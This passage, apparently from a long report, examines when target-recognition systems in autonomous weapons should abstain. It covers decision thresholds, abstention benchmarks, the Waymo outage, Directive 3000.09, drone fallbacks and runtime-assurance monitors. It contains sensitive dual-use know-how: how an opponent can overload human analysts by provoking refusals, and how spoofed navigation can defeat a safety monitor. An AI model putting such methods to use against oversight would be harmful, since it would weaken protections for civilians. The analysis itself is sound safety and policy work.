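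The update also needs the correct answer each time. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock prices, where the next day's trading supplies the answer. A one-way attack drone destroys itself, and often nobody confirms what it hit. The vehicles it passed over get no labels. If the system counted unconfirmed predictions as correct, αₜ would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 after 200 of them, and the lists would get shorter without any evidence that the model was right.

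### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar conditions

A system needs both confidence scores and familiarity scores because they are designed for different problems. Confidence scores are designed for images that are ambiguous even in familiar conditions, as when trees hide half a vehicle, while familiarity scores are designed for images that may be clear but show a vehicle type missing from training.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found that improving the detection of unfamiliar images often worsened the overall decision about whether to answer. A detector designed only to find unfamiliar images can rate a blurred photograph of a known truck as safe, even though the model is likely to mislabel it. A developer should therefore judge the check for unfamiliar images and the check for likely mislabeling together, by the errors that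 remain after both.

One way to combine them is to estimate the chance that the label is correct. Let u be the probability that the image is unfamiliar, p the chance of a correct label if it is familiar, and r the chance of a correct label if it isn't. By Chow's rule, the system should answer when

(1 − u)p + ur ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the rule treats four invented images as follows:

| Image | p | u | r | Chance of a correct label | Decision |
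|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a tank on the familiar range | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0 | 94% | Answer |
| Vehicle half hidden by trees | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0 | 54% | Abstain |
| Clear view of what may be a new vehicle type | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 | 57% | Abstain |
| Known vehicle in light snow | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 85% | Answer |

The last two rows differ only in r, which is zero for a new vehicle type. For a new setting, developers can estimate r by testing the model on places or seasons held out of training. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a more general rule with separate penalties for mistakes on familiar images and for answers to unfamiliar ones. This rule reduces to Chow's rule when there is no penalty for answering on unfamiliar images.

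Evidence from a whole batch of images can enter through u. If π is the share of images that are unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives

u / (1 − u) = [π / (1 − π)] · [p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)]

If an image is equally likely under both conditions, the last ratio is 1 and u equals the share of images that are unfamiliar. When that share is 1%, a label with p = 0.95 and r = 0 has a 94% chance of being correct. If a batch test suggests that the share is 50%, the chance falls to 48% and the system should abstain, even though the image and the model's confidence haven't changed.

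The hard part is estimating the probability of unfamiliar images without examples of them. *SCOD* (2024) proposes using familiar images and an unlabeled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones to learn when to give no answer. An army could collect such a mixture on its first flights over a new theater.

### Language and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, can say that they don't know, but tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they often fail to do so when they should. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made science questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of a picture. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL abstained on only 1% to 5% of these questions. Warnings about the consequences of errors raised the rates to between 18% and 42%. Adding a second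 step in which the model checked its own answer raised Claude's rate to 83%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 38%. The models abstained more readily when evidence was missing than when it was degraded or contradictory, so they may fail to abstain when a target is blurred or camouflaged. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), no model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall when deciding whether to abstain on blocked or misleading views. Among language models, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. A high abstention rate isn't enough either. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the model LLaVA caught 97% of unanswerable questions, but it did so by labeling almost every question unanswerable. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test them on both answerable and unanswerable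 questions.

### Unequal costs in targeting

Chow's rule as given above treats all errors alike. In targeting, missing a military vehicle and striking a civilian one are very different errors. Suppose a system can mark a vehicle as military, ignore it or refer it to an analyst. Give a missed military vehicle a cost of 1, a strike on a civilian vehicle a cost of 100 and a referral a cost of 0.2. If p is the probability that the vehicle is military, the expected costs are

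mark: 100(1 − p)  ignore: p  refer: 0.2

The system should ignore the vehicle if p is below 0.2, mark it if p is at least 0.998, and refer it otherwise. With the single threshold of 0.8, it would mark a vehicle that has a 10% chance of being civilian, for an expected loss of 10 instead of the 0.2 from referring it.

These numbers are invented, and choosing real ones is a moral and legal decision that statistics can't settle. But any threshold implies such a choice. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for working out the implied penalties from the thresholds. In this example, if the penalty is 1 for a missed truck and 0.2 for a referral, marking vehicles at p = 0.8 implies a penalty of 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 for a strike on a civilian vehicle, which makes it no worse than a missed truck.

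A threshold of 0.998 is also very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of marked vehicles are civilian, an army would need to check about 1,500 independent marked vehicles and find no errors. It would need new evidence for each theater, because the share of civilian traffic changes. Until it has that evidence, the safer policy is to refer every vehicle that the system would mark.

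The harm from a referral also varies. It increases when analysts are busy, and it includes their own mistakes, which learned deferral is designed to account for. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that avoid having to quantify this harm by limiting the share of cases the system may refuse. Such a limit keeps the workload manageable, but in a difficult theater it forces the system to classify images that it should refuse.

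### An opponent who provokes abstention

Abstaining can defend against deliberate deception. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) proposed classifiers that give no answer when an attacker may have altered the image. They reasoned that in many safety-critical uses, abstaining is less harmful than making an error. But, as with the striped trucks, refusals help an opponent if no one is free to check the images.

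Suppose a system processes 10,000 images an hour and refers 5% of them, or 500, to analysts who can check 1,000 an hour. If strange paint and netting raise the referral rate to 30%, the analysts receive 3,000 images an hour and 2,000 go unchecked. An opponent can therefore overload the analysts by making enough vehicles look odd, without having to make a tank look like a truck.

Researchers have studied digital versions of this attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attacker who makes small changes to an image to lengthen the list of possible labels until it is uninformative. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024) treats attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which the defender tries to keep the lists short without losing the guarantee. These attackers alter pixels,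 so the results don't show how well paint would work.

The defenses have drawbacks too. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that two methods of training models to resist attacks improved their accuracy under attack but often made the lists of possible labels longer. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier must give up some ordinary performance to gain robustness, whatever algorithm chooses the cases to refuse.

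Lowering the confidence threshold to clear the backlog would help the opponent by replacing missing labels with wrong ones. It is better to decide in advance which images analysts check first. They could start with the roads that matter most, then check a random sample of the other images so that the opponent can't predict which ones they will skip. If refusals rise on one road while the weather and the sensor stay the same, someone there may be altering vehicles, so that road deserves a closer look.

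## What an autonomous system does when it leaves its tested conditions

When a recognizer abstains from labeling an image, the vehicle carrying it is still moving. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 meters every second, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover. Designers have to decide what the vehicle does next, and that action has to work in the same unfamiliar conditions that made the recognizer abstain. This problem is more publicly documented in self-driving cars than in weapons, because the cars get stuck on city streets where anyone can film them.

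### The operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which defines the vocabulary of automated driving, uses "operational design domain" to mean the stated conditions for which developers designed an automated system. One car's domain might be the streets of a single city, at speeds up to 70 km/h, in any weather except snow. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that the car is safe within those conditions and detects when they no longer hold. The car must then hand control to a human driver or reach a minimal risk condition.

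SAE's *J3016* (2018), which defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "fallback" for what happens when an automated car leaves the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain. According to IT Law Wiki's *DDT fallback*, a system failure that affects driving also triggers the fallback. The levels depend partly on who is responsible for it. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the car has to manage without one.

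The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the J3016 definition of a minimal risk condition: a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. Parking at the curb and stopping in a traffic lane could both qualify, depending on what still works in the car. A 2022 commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research center, calls the term ambiguous. The definition also covers only crash risk, so a car stopped in a lane with its hazard lights on could meet it while blocking a fire engine.

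To check that it is inside its domain, a car compares each listed condition with a measurement, so it can miss a condition that nobody thought to list. Position, time and speed limit are easy to check with a map and a clock. Fog and snow are harder, because the car has to judge them with the same sensors they impair. The car also has to detect a change early enough to respond safely. At 100 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 105 meters to stop. If it reacts only when visibility has fallen to 80 meters, it can't stop within the distance it can see.

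### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo froze in the middle of rides, and that videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

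Waymo described the incident in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its designers had planned for dark traffic signals, which the cars treat as four-way stops, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the confirmation requests spiked. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

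The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal. But Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that got stuck. One failure for every 100 successful crossings would have meant about 70 stuck cars, enough to block many intersections.

Some of the robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS pointed out that staff may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If the first car to request help is stuck behind the tenth, for example, answering requests in the order they arrive won't free it.

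Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began sending all its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The outage information addresses the cause of the backlog, because each car no longer has to detect the outage separately. However, fewer confirmations mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. Police were directing traffic at some intersections that day, and a car that relied only on the outage information could treat one of those as an ordinary four-way stop.

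### When many machines ask for help at once

Suppose a company has 600 cars on the road and 10 people answering their requests for help, and each request takes a minute to answer. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every two hours. That makes about 5 requests a minute, so the staff are busy half the time and a car rarely waits.

During a power cut, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 10 requests a minute. With 600 cars, each car therefore gets an answer about once an hour:

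600 cars / 10 answers per minute = 60 minutes = 20 driving + 39 waiting + 1 being answered

At any moment, about 390 of the 600 cars are stopped and waiting. Doubling the staff would cut the average wait to 9 minutes, but 180 cars would still be waiting. Sending every car information about the outage could work better. If this reduced requests to one per car for every 80 minutes of driving, the cars would make about 7 requests a minute, which the original 10 people could handle.

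Operators would not have predicted this surge in requests using ordinary records. If cars asked for help independently, at an average of 5 requests a minute, a minute with 30 requests would practically never occur. The power cut makes the requests arrive together because it affects every car. A snowfall would likewise cause a surge in requests from a fleet of drones that refer unfamiliar images to analysts.

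Giving the whole fleet one answer would clear such a backlog, but any mistake in that answer would affect every machine. That risk may be acceptable for a rule about stopping at intersections, but if an officer wrongly told every weapon to trust its recognizer in snow, the error could lead to many wrong strikes.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on autonomous weapons has a provision similar to Waymo's confirmation request. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.

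The weapon must also complete an engagement within limits on time, area and other conditions that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the limit on area was new in 2023, and that "sufficient confidence" replaced the 2012 version's stricter word, "ensure".

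Several provisions bear directly on a change of theater:

- Before fielding, senior officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the input data and the weapon's use.
- Tests must show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly.
- A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment, its targets or the expected countermeasures differ substantially.
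- Commanders must use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing.

The directive doesn't define "substantially" or set a minimum accuracy. It also states that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging targets.

The rule about ending an engagement works only if the weapon can detect that it has exceeded a limit. A clock can show that time has run out, and a position fix can show that the weapon has left its area. To detect that snow has made its labels unreliable, the weapon needs context detection, which has all the weaknesses of drift alarms. If the weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier with high confidence while inside its area and time limit, the rule will not end the engagement.

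Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, don't need the senior review, and neither do some supervised defensive systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

The requirements above come from the directive's 2023 text, and the Pentagon may have updated it since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A House committee also wants the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants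 Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Evidence about how closely programs follow such policies is limited. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. This suggests that some teams build a system before deciding who will monitor it. It doesn't show that three weapons broke the directive, because the projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage.

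### The Red Cross position and the American reply

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be limited in where, for how long and on what scale they operate. They could attack only certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature, and only in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to step in or switch them off in time.

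On the first day in a new theater, a commander can't know a recognizer's error rate, but can limit where and how long a weapon searches. The expected number of civilian vehicles mistaken for targets is the number the weapon encounters multiplied by the recognizer's error rate on them, so these limits reduce it whatever the error rate is. For example, a weapon that searches a small area for ten minutes might encounter 5 civilian vehicles, while one that searches a large area for two hours might encounter 500. At an error rate of 1%, the expected numbers of mistakes are 0.05 and 5. If new terrain raises the rate to 10%, they rise to 0.5 and 50.

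The United States prefers to rely on testing, legal review and the responsibility of commanders. Its directive requires people who authorize or operate autonomous weapons to use them with care and in accordance with the law of war. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force against people, but they need senior approval. The directive describes human control as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement that this wording is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

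The practical argument for this flexibility is that a fixed limit suited to a crowded city could be pointless at sea, and could make a weapon useless against moving targets. Just Security describes a drone swarm launched at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. At 30 km/h, a tank could have traveled 10 km in any direction, so the drones would have to search 314 km². A strict geographic limit would end the mission, but without one the drones would search an area that no one had checked for civilians.

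Testing and command responsibility don't solve the problem of a new theater by themselves. A commander can take responsibility for a weapon without being able to know its error rate there. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons also depends on testing, since someone has to determine which weapons are predictable and under what conditions. The case for adding limits on where and how long a weapon can operate is that they restrict the harm when tests don't predict how the weapon performs.

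The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organizations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reports that countries still disagree even on how to define these weapons.

### Fallbacks for a drone

A drone that can't trust its recognizer has four main options. Each depends on different equipment, so jamming affects them differently.

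| Fallback | What it needs | If the command link is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Known position, safe route, enough battery | Possible if the drone can still navigate |
| Loiter (circle and wait) | Spare battery, safe airspace | Possible, and the link may recover |
| Hand over to an operator | Working link, a person with time and enough information | Impossible until the link recovers |
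| Abort the attack | A rule on board or an order from the operator, and somewhere safe to go | Possible only with a rule on board |

The options also draw on the same limited flight time. Suppose a drone's battery lasts 60 minutes and it has flown for 20 minutes to reach its search area. It needs 20 minutes to return and a reserve of 5, so it can wait for an operator for at most 15 minutes. If a headwind makes the return flight take 30 minutes, it can wait for only 5.

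Jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the command link. A drone can then estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error builds up. If the error is 5% of the distance flown, the drone is 1 km off after 20 km. The drone can also compare its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Snow that confuses the recognizer could also make those pictures useless, so the drone might correctly abstain and then fail to find its way home. A fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on whatever has just failed.

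Aborting is especially difficult for a one-way attack drone, because it carries explosives, has to come down somewhere, and may have no means of landing. The safest place to come down depends on where people are, which an old map may not show.

### What weapons do when the link fails

Drones commonly fly home along a preset route when they lose their data link, but public accounts of attack drones more often describe them continuing the attack. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, although operators largely piloted them until the final dive. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and use onboard software to identify and prioritize targets.

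Continuing an attack outside tested conditions can be reasonable if an operator has already chosen the target and the drone is seconds from reaching it. The risk is greater when the drone also chooses the target. Russia's V2U can reportedly select and attack targets where jamming prevents radio control. Analysts disagree about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones carried out similar attacks in Libya, and the manufacturer disputes that they did.

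When one of Anduril's Altius drones finds a possible target, it hands the final decision to engage or abort to an operator, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview. Like Ukraine's policy of human authorization, this gives a person a chance to catch a recognition error, but it requires a communications link to the drone and enough time for the operator to assess the target.

These accounts come from companies, intelligence services and analysts, not from published tests. None of the weapons in Just Security's examples breaks off an attack because its recognizer detects unfamiliar conditions. The directive requires a weapon to stop or request human input when it can't stay within its limits, but that doesn't show that fielded weapons do so.

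### A simple monitor over a complex model

A neural network that steers a drone or chooses its targets is too complicated for engineers to prove that it always behaves safely. One solution, called runtime assurance, is to leave the network in charge most of the time and add a much simpler program that can override it. The full system has three parts: the network, a simple backup controller and a monitor that decides which of them is in control.

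The monitor uses a set R of recoverable states, meaning positions and speeds from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. If s is the present state and a is the action that the complex controller proposes, the rule is

use a if next(s, a) is in R for every plausible error; otherwise use the backup

If the machine starts in R, each step keeps it in R, whatever the neural network outputs. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and their assumptions about the machine.

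Take a drone that must not leave its authorized area. The backup turns it around, and the radius of the turn is

r = v² / (g · tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 30 m/s and 45°, the radius is 92 meters. If the drone needs one second to respond, it covers another 30 meters. If its position could be wrong by 50 meters, the monitor has to order the turn at least 172 meters from the boundary.

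If jamming increases the possible position error to 500 meters, the margin grows to 622 meters, and an area 1 km wide no longer contains any point that the monitor can accept. The drone should then leave or abort, even if its recognizer is working correctly. If the monitor still uses an error of 50 meters, the proof no longer applies. False satellite signals could therefore cause a correctly programmed monitor to fail.

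A monitor of this kind can enforce limits on place, duration and number of attacks, which covers much of what the ICRC wants. It can't verify the type of target so easily, because no short formula can determine whether an image shows a tank. Narrow target categories are easier to check. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar emitters, and a simple program can test whether a signal has the expected frequency and pulse pattern, but not whether the radar is next to a hospital.

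A monitor for target recognition could act on the metadata checks and familiarity scores described earlier. Engineers can prove that the monitor responds correctly to these signals, but not that the signals detect every dangerous change.

The US Air Force has used a related safeguard on F-16 fighters since 2014. A program compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This shows that armed forces will accept an automatic override when the danger is easy to calculate and the safe action is clear. Using the same design to stop a weapon whose target recognizer is in unfamiliar conditions is still only a proposal.
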